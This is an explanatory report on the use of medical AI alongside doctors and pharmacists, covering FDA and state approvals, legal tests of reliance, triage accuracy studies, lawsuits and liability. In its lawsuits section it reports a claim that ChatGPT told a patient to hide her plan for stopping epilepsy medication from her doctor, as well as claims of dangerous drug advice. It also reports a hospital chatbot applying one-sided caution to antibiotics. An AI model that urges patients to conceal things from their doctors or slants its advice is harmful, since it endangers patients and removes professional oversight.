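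A developer can also have its AI withhold recommendations when its confidence is low. The AI at Cedars-Sinai Connect did this in about one in five visits with complete records (133 of 639), when it could not determine whether the patient needed emergency care. The doctors then had to form their own view, with only a prompt to consider an emergency referral. The design is sensible, but Zeltzer and colleagues left those visits out of their comparison, so their results don't show whether it prevented mistakes. The design also can't help with mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

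More time should help, and Giorgetti and colleagues recommend giving doctors enough to evaluate the AI's output critically. But the trials with planted errors did not compare short reviews with long ones, and the 2025 trial shows that a doctor can have 12 minutes and still follow bad advice. A deadline such as Alan's 15 minutes limits how long a mistake can stand but does not determine how carefully the doctor reads. In Boston, clinicians sometimes did not receive AMIE's notes before a visit, so their reading time made no difference in those cases.

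Sampling, which Utah plans to use once its pilots pass their early stages, is mainly useful for finding faults that repeat. If reviewers read 10% of chats and catch 60% of the mistakes in them, they find only 6% of all mistakes. A clinic can improve its sample by looking first at cases where two opinions differ, much as Zeltzer and colleagues did, but it should still read some where they agree, because both can be wrong. In about 5% of the visits at Cedars-Sinai Connect, the raters judged both the AI's recommendation and the doctor's decision inadequate or potentially harmful.

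A clinic could also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to the queue and blocking it from reaching a patient. Airports do something similar when they project fictional weapons onto X-ray images of bags. If the clinic tried this with the ibuprofen draft, it would soon learn how many of its doctors open the record before they approve.

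## When it is reasonable to rely on an AI approved for the role

Professionals miss many of an AI's mistakes, so a patient in a mixed chat often depends on the AI being right. She may feel safer if someone has approved it. Whether the approval should reassure her depends on what it was based on, which can range from a clinical trial to a manager's opinion of a sales demonstration.

### What different approvals show

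The FDA usually asks for the most evidence. It treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show, usually with trials in patients, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most others need only clearance, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through a route called De Novo.

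The FDA authorises a medical AI for a stated use. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, an AI that checks photographs of the retina for damage and decides on its own whether someone with diabetes needs to see a specialist. The maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified about 87% of those with significant damage and 90% of those without. A clinic can reasonably rely on those figures for similar patients, but they don't measure how well the AI detects other eye diseases.

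A maker generally needs new permission to change an authorised device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, makers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for specified changes in advance. Retraining an eye scanner on more photographs fits such a plan quite well. Replacing a chatbot's language model would be much harder to describe beforehand, because the new model might behave differently in any conversation.

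Much of the software that helps doctors never goes to the FDA. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and it lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options. It now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

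The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. An AI may therefore need the FDA's permission to recommend a drug to a patient, even if it could make the same recommendation to a doctor without permission. The exemption is based on the assumption that the doctor will check the recommendation herself. She could easily mistake it for a judgment by the FDA that the AI is harmless, when it is possible that no regulator has tested how often the AI is wrong.

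A state pilot such as Utah's is mainly permission to collect evidence and carries no endorsement. A company can propose its own safety benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must accept them. Most of the testing then takes place on the company's own customers. The office describes an agreement as covering "one described product", but its FAQ has no rule for when a new model makes it a different product. Unless the individual agreement covers model changes, a company could meet its benchmark with one model and renew prescriptions with another.

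England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law as a firm. This kind of authorisation doesn't certify how often the AI fills in a claim form correctly. It presumably also stays in force if the firm changes the model, since the firm's named solicitors are accountable for the result either way.

An employer may approve an AI after testing it carefully on its own patients, or without testing it at all. Hundreds of American hospitals used an algorithm from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan's hospital. A nurse at another hospital could not have known this from her hospital's decision to use the algorithm.

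| Approval | What it covers | Evidence about performance | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA premarket approval | A high-risk device for a stated use | Usually trials in patients | The FDA must approve changes that affect safety or effectiveness |
| FDA clearance | A device for a stated use | Comparison with an older device, sometimes with clinical data | A significant change needs new clearance, unless the FDA accepted a plan for it |
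| Utah pilot | One company's product and its tasks | Mostly results from the pilot itself | No general rule in the state's FAQ |
| Authorisation of a law firm | The firm | The firm's plans for checking its work | The firm stays authorised and responsible |
| Employer's permission | Use within one organisation | Whatever the employer chose to test | The employer decides |

### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

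Approval can also affect whether an injured patient may sue. In 1996 a doctor widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the maker under New York law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. The catheter had premarket approval, and a 1976 federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the FDA's. A verdict that the approved design was unsafe would have imposed such a requirement.

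Clearance usually has no such effect. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a woman sue over a pacemaker that had failed, because the FDA had checked that it was equivalent to an older model, not that it was safe. The agency then spent about 1,200 hours on the average approval and 20 on the average clearance. Nearly all medical AI has come through clearance or De Novo, so developers can seldom use *Riegel* as a defense, although the law on De Novo devices is less settled.

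Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue a maker that broke the FDA's requirements, so a developer that replaced an approved model without permission might lose its protection. *Riegel* doesn't protect the doctor or the clinic, who are still liable for their own negligence. Utah's pilots don't block lawsuits either. The Utah Department of Commerce states that its agreement with Legion Health waives no liability or legal remedy if a patient is harmed.

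The approval that gives a person the most evidence for trusting a medical AI is therefore also the one most likely to stop her from suing the developer if the AI injures her.

### How courts judge reliance on human experts

American tax law has one of the clearest tests of when a person may rely on an expert, because taxpayers often try to avoid penalties by showing that they followed advice. The U.S. Tax Court's *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r* (2000) concerned doctors whose practices had bought life insurance through supposed employee benefit plans and deducted the cost. Under that decision, The Tax Adviser explains, taxpayers must show that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, that they gave the adviser all the necessary and accurate information, and that they actually relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith.

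The doctors lost, largely because they had relied on people who were selling the plans. A patient has the same reason to be careful with an AI company's claims about how accurate its AI is.

Freeman Law's *IRS Tax Penalties and the Tax Professional Reliance Defense* says that even a taxpayer who passes the test must read the finished return and notice anything obviously wrong. The Supreme Court set a similar limit in *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Golding & Golding's *How to Establish Professional Reliance for IRS Penalty Waivers* quotes the court's view that most taxpayers cannot spot an error in an expert's advice, so it is reasonable for them to follow it. But the court refused to excuse Boyle, whose lawyer had filed a return late, because knowing about a deadline and meeting it takes no expertise.

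Courts have mostly rejected taxpayers' claims that they reasonably relied on tax software. In a 2010 case, a taxpayer named Lam compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then the treasury secretary, who had also used TurboTax and made mistakes on his taxes. The court answered that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it", as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010). The court also noted that she had not relied on a professional preparer, according to Don't Mess With Taxes. In 2017 it gave the same answer about software to a man who blamed TurboTax for two years of mistakes, as The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* reports. In another case, a couple blamed a feature of their software for an error in their mortgage interest, but Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* explains that not reading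 the return hurt their case.

These rulings mostly concern programs that do calculations with the figures people type in. A chatbot that chooses the questions and interprets the answers does much more of an adviser's work. One court has already been more sympathetic to a software user. According to the tax lawyer Christine Concepcion, it let a taxpayer named Huang pursue her claim that she had relied on TurboTax in good faith to handle complicated international reporting rules, much as she might have relied on a professional. The court only had to decide whether her claim was plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish that software counts as an adviser.

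Claims for negligent misstatement follow a similar logic. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that someone with special knowledge can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on what they say. The agency's claim still failed, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the same court limited the duty to advice that people use for the purpose the adviser had in mind. It rejected a claim by an investor who had used a company's audited accounts to decide whether to take it over, because auditors check accounts for a different purpose.

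A patient who asks an AI approved for acne about chest pain is in much the same position as that investor. But a disclaimer may protect the company less than it protected Heller's bank. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company can lose even when the correct answer is one click away. A clinic that invites patients to act on its advice can also hardly claim it didn't expect them to.

In Germany, doctors from different specialties who treat the same patient may trust each other to do their work properly unless something looks wrong. Courts in Austria, Italy and Spain apply similar rules. The German rule does not excuse doctors from coordinating when their methods could be dangerous together, a limit that matters for mixed chats. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice considered an operation to correct a child's squint. The anaesthetist supplied a high concentration of oxygen, the surgeon used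 a hot instrument to stop some bleeding, and a fire badly burned the child's face. Each method was ordinary, but the court held that the doctors should have coordinated because the combination was dangerous.

These rules excuse reliance under roughly the same conditions:

- The task is within the adviser's scope. An accountant's advice on a divorce doesn't pass, and neither does a skin AI's advice on the heart.
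- Someone has tested the adviser's competence. For a person, that means examinations and a licence, and for an AI it means results on similar cases.
- The adviser had the relevant facts.
- Nothing signalled an error, such as a dose ten times the usual one.
- The stakes didn't call for a separate check. The tax test doesn't mention this, but negligence law generally expects more care when the possible harm is severe and a check is cheap.

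The condition about facts needs adjusting for medicine. The tax test makes the client responsible for giving full information, which is fair to a client who knows she sold shares. Patients often can't tell which facts matter, as the knee case shows. It seems fairer to ask only that patients answer honestly, and to make the developer and the clinic responsible for the questions.

### How well people use an AI's advice

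Many people already use chatbots to decide whether they need a professional. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information gave this as a major reason. But even a chatbot that can produce the right answer may not help the person who asks.

In a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, 1,298 adults in Britain read descriptions of ten medical situations, such as a headache after a night of drinking, and decided what was wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or no chatbot, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Most of those without a chatbot used a search engine.

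Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right action in 56% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. When people had to describe the problem themselves, those figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than in the group without a chatbot. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the group without a chatbot did better at naming the condition, getting more than 40% right.

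*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the drop from 95% to 34% partly to people, who left out details or misunderstood the answers, and partly to the chatbots, which sometimes gave too much weight to a single word or answered similar descriptions differently. The participants weren't ill, and someone who really has the headache might describe it better, or worse if she is frightened. Newer models have far surpassed all three chatbots. Still, a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the drop, so a model with more of it might not help people much unless it also asks better questions, as AMIE did in Boston.

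The best-known test of a current consumer product is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's health service from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions, and had the AI choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

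Most attention went to the finding that the AI recommended care that was too slow for 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses. The AI recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and in five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For four emergencies that were more obvious, including a stroke and meningitis, it recommended going to the emergency department in all 128 answers. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of its answers about problems that people could have watched at home.

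Its crisis messages were even less predictable, so nobody could reasonably rely on them as a safeguard. One case involved a suicidal patient who had thought of a method. A message offering crisis help appeared in all 16 answers when the case described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added vital signs and laboratory results.

According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect normal use, because people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and add details. The researchers had made the AI answer with one letter and told it not to wait for more information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these restrictions mattered. They gave one version of each original case to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,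 including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

With the original instructions, the models recommended care that was too slow in 17% of their answers about the same two illnesses. When the patient's message was worded naturally and the model could reply in its own words, 50% of replies were scored as too slow. But all of those replies advised the patient to be seen the same day, which counted as a failure because the scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". In 60% of the free-form replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A study that allows only one message can't measure what happens after the patient does so.

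The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often today's chatbots miss emergencies. The newer study is only partly reassuring. Across all 60 cases, about one in five answers fell outside the range the original doctors had accepted, although a clinician who read a sample of 23 replies judged 20 safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and newer models have since surpassed the six they used.

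Ada, a symptom checker that the European Union regulates as a medical device, is closer to an approved AI in a mixed chat. The Portuguese hospital group CUF built it into its app. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,470 adults who used it between November 2023 and October 2024. Each person stated where they planned to seek care, answered Ada's questions, and read a report with possible causes and advice on urgency, and a third changed their plan straight away.

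The researchers also found out what 721 of them did. Doctors judged the care appropriate for 64% of the patients whose records they could assess outside the emergency department, compared with 30% for the same patients' original plans. Most of this large improvement can't have come from the report alone, because people's plans had improved only from 30% to 35% directly after they read it. The app then showed them links for booking a suitable appointment, and the convenience of those links may have helped more than the medical advice. Without a control group, the researchers couldn't rule out that some people would have changed their minds anyway. Only about 4% of the people invited took part.

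Ada gave the most appropriate advice on urgency in 77% of cases, but people didn't always follow it when it was right. Two patients had planned to go to the emergency department, and Ada agreed, but both saw another kind of doctor instead. One turned out to have pneumonia and the other a suspected broken wrist. Cotte and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a symptom checker raised laypeople's accuracy at judging urgency from 53% to 65%. Participants changed their minds more often after using it than after using a general chatbot. This is some evidence that an AI built for one task can help people more than a general one.

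People may also trust an AI over the professional who joins later. In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation about 95% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so its effect on those who did was probably about five times as large.

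In surveys, patients with access to the AI were less satisfied and less willing to follow their doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues could not determine whether the changes were good for patients. Doctors in China often prescribe too many antibiotics, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers trained the AI to be wary of drugs because recommending one could lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. Each warning may be accurate, so an approver that grades answers one at a time could easily miss this kind of bias.

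*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found only four eligible studies, all of tools that followed fixed rules. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that studies using written cases and patients already at a clinic are not enough. They want researchers to recruit people at home before they fall ill, then record their symptoms and the care they use. Such studies would be slow and expensive, but they would show whether people who rely on an AI end up better off.

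### An AI-renewed prescription

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. His state has approved an AI to renew it. Doctors no longer review each renewal beforehand, but a supervising doctor's name is on every prescription. A heart specialist has just put the man on a second drug, spironolactone. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, and together they can raise it enough to cause a dangerous heart rhythm. When doctors combine them, they order blood tests. The AI renews the lisinopril for 90 days, and nobody has arranged a test.

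The patient knows he is asking for an ordinary renewal, which is the task the state approved. He can't judge how well anyone tested the AI. If the AI asked about new medicines and he answered no because he was in a hurry, his reliance was not reasonable. If it never asked, he had no reason to think the new drug mattered. If he named the drug and the AI renewed his prescription anyway, his case for relying on it is very strong, because he had given it the one fact it needed.

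The pharmacist has more information. Before dispensing, American pharmacists generally have to check a prescription against the other drugs they know a patient takes. If the patient collects both drugs from her pharmacy, her computer will probably warn her about the combination. Once warned, she can't reasonably assume that the AI dealt with it, and she should ask whether anyone is monitoring his potassium. In Utah's pilots, she could send that question directly to a doctor at the company.

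But if he collects the spironolactone somewhere else and her system doesn't show it, she depends on the AI to have asked him, much as a German surgeon depends on the anaesthetist.

How much the supervising doctor may assume depends on the stage of the approval. As long as she has to approve every renewal before it goes out, she can't defend a careless review by saying that the state approved the AI, because the state allowed the AI to work only if she reviewed its renewals. At the later stage, nobody expects her to have read this man's chat. She can reasonably rely on the AI if she knows that it asks about new drugs and compares the answers with dispensing records, and if she has seen good results for this group of medicines. If last month's sample included two renewals with the same fault, she should have had the company stop such renewals until it corrected the AI.

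All three people could rely on one another in a circle, with the patient trusting the doctor's name, the doctor trusting the pharmacist's computer, and the pharmacist trusting the AI's questions. The German court's reasoning about the operating-room fire suggests that the company should make one party responsible for checking drug combinations and tell the others who it is.

### Whether approval is pointless if people must still check

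Some people argue that approving an AI achieves little if everyone must then recheck its work. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about human experts in *Boyle*, saying that making a taxpayer seek a second opinion would defeat the purpose of consulting an expert.

A person can check work without redoing it. Suppose a doctor renewing a prescription needs ten minutes to fully reassess the patient, but only 30 seconds to confirm the drug, the dose and the list of other medicines. For 1,000 renewals, reassessment would take about 167 hours and confirmation just over eight. If the approver has good evidence that the AI judges ordinary renewals well, the doctor can skip the reassessment and spend her time on facts the AI may have lacked. The patient can check that the name and dose on the bottle are right, just as a taxpayer can check a deadline, but nobody should expect him to evaluate the treatment.

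The objection does hold for approvals that depend on a full human review, such as the FDA's exemption for decision-support software and the first stage of Utah's pilots. The AI can still save time by collecting the history and writing a draft, but the professional can't treat the approval as a reason to review less. A clinic that tells its doctors to approve such drafts in forty seconds is assuming a permission it wasn't given.

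### Whether a good average says anything about one conversation

Critics also argue that approval of a general system is weak evidence of how it will behave in any one conversation. The same is true of a medical licence, which doesn't guarantee that a doctor will be attentive on a particular afternoon. Berz explains that the law holds people to a common standard so that others can count on reasonable conduct without investigating each person. An AI's average performance can serve a similar purpose. If it gives dangerous advice in one chat in 1,000, a patient who knows nothing else about her risk of getting such advice can reasonably estimate it at about one in 1,000.

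Often, though, she does know something else. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the AI recommended care that was too slow in 9% of its answers to cases with a single correct level of urgency, but in 88% of its answers for the patient with asthma. Someone with asthma who relied on the average would have underestimated her risk about tenfold. How she describes her problem can matter too. In the borderline cases, adding a remark meant to sway the AI, such as that friends thought the problem was minor, raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.

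A narrow approval reduces this problem, because results from 1,000 renewals of blood pressure tablets are a better guide to the next such renewal than an average over all of medicine. The approver can also publish separate results for the groups most likely to differ from the average, such as older patients or people who take several drugs.

Berz proposes that doctors should get two kinds of information about an AI, one before the hospital adopts it and one with each recommendation. Approval can supply only the first. In a mixed chat, the second could be a short note listing the facts behind the advice, the records the AI couldn't open, and any part of the question outside its approved task. A line saying that the advice didn't account for her other medicines would have given the woman with the sore knee and her doctor a reason to check.

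## Who pays when the advice causes harm

No court seems to have decided a claim over advice from a chat that included both a professional and an AI assistant. The people who sued over an AI's health advice in 2026 mostly blamed ChatGPT, with no professional in the conversation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a college student's family sued OpenAI in May over his overdose, claiming that ChatGPT had recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug. In July, a Florida man's lawsuit claimed that ChatGPT's advice had nearly killed him and accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. None of these cases seems to have reached a judgment.

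Another suit involves a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle who had a doctor but also consulted ChatGPT. Her parents say she died after following its plan for stopping her epilepsy drug. They claim the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising urgent situations, according to גואטה (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet. The doctor was not in the chat, so the case is unlikely to settle what a professional who can read the AI's messages should notice.

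In Britain, people have begun to complain about professionals' own use of AI. In an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. According to Patient Safety Learning, the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage and investigated the other two.

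### Sampson v. HeartWise

The closest decided case, the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), concerned screening software. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for a heart check in August 2015, months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a set of tests under licence from HeartWise. HeartWise's staff in Texas typed the results into software that labelled each one normal or abnormal, and no doctor reviewed the report before the company sent it back.

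A doctor at the clinic then read the report. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had "a clean bill of health". He died 17 days later of an undiagnosed heart condition. The clinic's doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film of Sampson's heart before he died.

The court decided only which claims could continue. It ended the widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. It revived her fraud claim against the company because she had substantial evidence that Sampson reasonably relied on the company's statements about its programme. Her fraud claim against the clinic failed because she could not show that he would have acted differently without the HeartWise material in its waiting room. Her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors survived for a procedural reason, so the court did not rule on whether they had been careless.

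The fraud claim against the developer survived. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) is therefore incomplete when it reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. A company that advertises a mixed chat could face a similar claim if it exaggerates what its AI can do, even if its contract leaves every medical decision to the clinic.

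### What an injured patient has to prove

A patient who sues has to connect her injury to a particular failure. In a mixed chat, she may need to show which message she acted on, who wrote it, what the professional saw, and which version of the AI was running. Other people hold most of that evidence:

| What she needs to show | Record that could settle it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which message she acted on | The transcript, with the time of each message | Patient and deployer |
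| Who wrote it | The edit history, comparing the AI's draft with the final message | Deployer |
| What the professional saw | A log of the files they opened and the time they spent | Deployer, or its software supplier |
| Which AI was running | The model version and the instructions it was following | Developer and deployer |
| Whether the developer knew of the fault | Test results and reports from other clinics | Developer |

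A transcript can be strong evidence by itself. The Florida complaint describes how ChatGPT first told the man to see a doctor, then dropped that advice in later conversations and suggested specific drugs, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. But the transcript of a mixed chat might not show whether a doctor edited a message or spent only forty seconds on it.

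In America, she can demand the other records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to produce the audit trail of a patient's electronic record, which shows who opened it and when. But discovery normally begins only after she sues, so she and her lawyer have to decide whether the case is worth the cost before seeing the best evidence.

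Someone also has to keep the records. NHS Resolution advises health organisations to record which AI tools and versions they were using at any given time, and why clinicians followed or overrode a recommendation. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot also document what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. This is practical for a doctor who consults a chatbot twice a day, but a doctor with a hundred drafts to approve will not write a paragraph about each, so the software would have to log her work automatically.

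Such a log could protect a doctor who opened the record and wrote back to the patient, but in the knee case it could help the patient, because it would show a forty-second review and an unopened record. Deleting the log would be risky for the clinic. If the clinic should already have expected a lawsuit, a court may let the jury assume that the log was unfavourable to it.

Even with complete records, the patient has to prove that the failure caused her injury. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, addressed this problem in a July 2026 legal statement. According to Pinsent Masons, it warned that an AI's opacity can make it hard to understand why it produced a particular result, and that courts may need expert evidence. Clyde & Co adds that if a doctor misused an AI, the patient must show what would probably have happened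 with proper use. That may be difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the AI would have said.

In the knee case, the patient's claim against the doctor avoids most of this difficulty. She only has to show that he would have seen the blood thinner if he had opened her record, and doesn't have to explain why the AI never asked about it. Her claim against the developer is harder to prove. An expert could replay the conversation a thousand times to see how often the AI skips the question, but only if the developer has kept that version of the model.

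Michelle Mello has pointed out a perverse result of these difficulties. Stanford HAI reports that a poorly performing AI that is hard to understand may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to explain, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque one caused the harm.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. The best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 and had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. In some versions the radiologist had no AI, in some the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the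 AI had found it.

When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7%, 65.2% and 63.5%. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. That makes sense, because a radiologist has good reason to dismiss an alarm from an AI that often raises false ones.

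In March 2026 the same team published an experiment on whether changing a radiologist's workflow would reduce perceived liability. All 282 participants read that an AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had wrongly found nothing. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had not met the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

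In a mixed chat, a doctor could similarly read the transcript and the record before seeing the AI's draft. This would probably improve both her review and her legal position, but it would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. It is also unknown whether a second reading protects a doctor when the AI has missed the problem too (AJMC, 2026). In the knee case, neither the doctor nor the AI caught the danger.

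In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how following an AI's advice affects people's judgments of a doctor whose patient comes to harm. In their invented case, a hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The sample included German doctors because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

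| The doctor's decision | American laypeople | German doctors | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows how much difference the AI's support made. Among Americans, it added about 0.4 points whether the dose was standard or unusual. German doctors gave it the most weight when the dose was unusual, adding almost 0.8 points, while German laypeople gave it hardly any in that case.

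### Whether doctors are at risk either way

These experiments suggest that a doctor takes a greater legal risk by overriding a correct AI than by following a wrong one. Participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing something the AI had found, but not for missing something the AI had also missed. Tacconelli and colleagues found that following unusual advice looked about as reasonable as rejecting it.

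Doctors are therefore mostly under pressure to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist can protect herself by ordering another scan, which costs money and may worry the patient needlessly. A doctor reviewing a chat might approve a draft she doubts and tell the patient to go to the emergency department if anything changes.

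But a doctor who agrees with the AI can still be found liable. About half of the participants in the 2025 study sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the brain bleed. The doctor in the knee case would probably fare no better if he had approved an AI's draft than if he had written the advice himself.

These judgments also came from individuals who read a short description, without cross-examination or discussion among jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants because they had failed attention checks or not finished the survey. Every patient in these experiments was harmed, so the experiments can't show how often following an AI prevents a lawsuit by preventing an injury. Most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although insurers consider what a jury might do when they decide how much to offer.

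Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. None of these experiments involved a doctor who had forty seconds to approve a chat message, and jurors might blame the doctor less if they knew that the clinic had set the pace.

### Contracts between clinics and developers

The most important term in these contracts is an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. A developer may ask a clinic to indemnify it against any claim arising from the clinic's use of the AI. The developer may also limit what the clinic can recover from it, for example to one year's fees. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, says AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility in this way, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap'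 in AI health guidance* (2026).

Such terms matter in England because patients there are likely to claim against the health service first. Clyde & Co explains that an NHS trust, which runs hospitals, cannot escape its duty to a patient by showing that its AI was defective. The trust has to pay the patient and then try to recover the money from the developer, under the contract or under a 1978 law that lets one liable party claim a contribution from another. NHS Resolution therefore advises organisations to make sure the manufacturer has enough insurance and the contract gives the organisation a clear way to recover its losses.

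The developer of a general-purpose model may be even harder to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that these developers will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. A clinic that wants the developer to share the cost would need to put that in a contract, either with the developer or through the company that sells it the chatbot.

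According to Stanford HAI, Mello thought hospitals had strong bargaining power in 2024 because many developers wanted their business and patient data. She advised hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers bear a fair share of liability and leave out disclaimers that shift it to users. A large hospital group can probably do this, but a two-doctor practice is more likely to be offered standard terms and may not have a lawyer read them.

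In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an issue brief in which the association still gives doctors some responsibilities and assigns others to developers and healthcare organisations. If lawmakers protected doctors without requiring developers to carry insurance, a patient could be left with a good claim against a small company that cannot pay.

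### What insurance covers

England's health service has the clearest position. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence in NHS care that involves AI, including in pilots and research. They still apply if an employee uses an unapproved AI to treat a patient, so a patient who proves negligence can expect to be compensated. The schemes don't pay to defend criminal charges such as gross negligence manslaughter.

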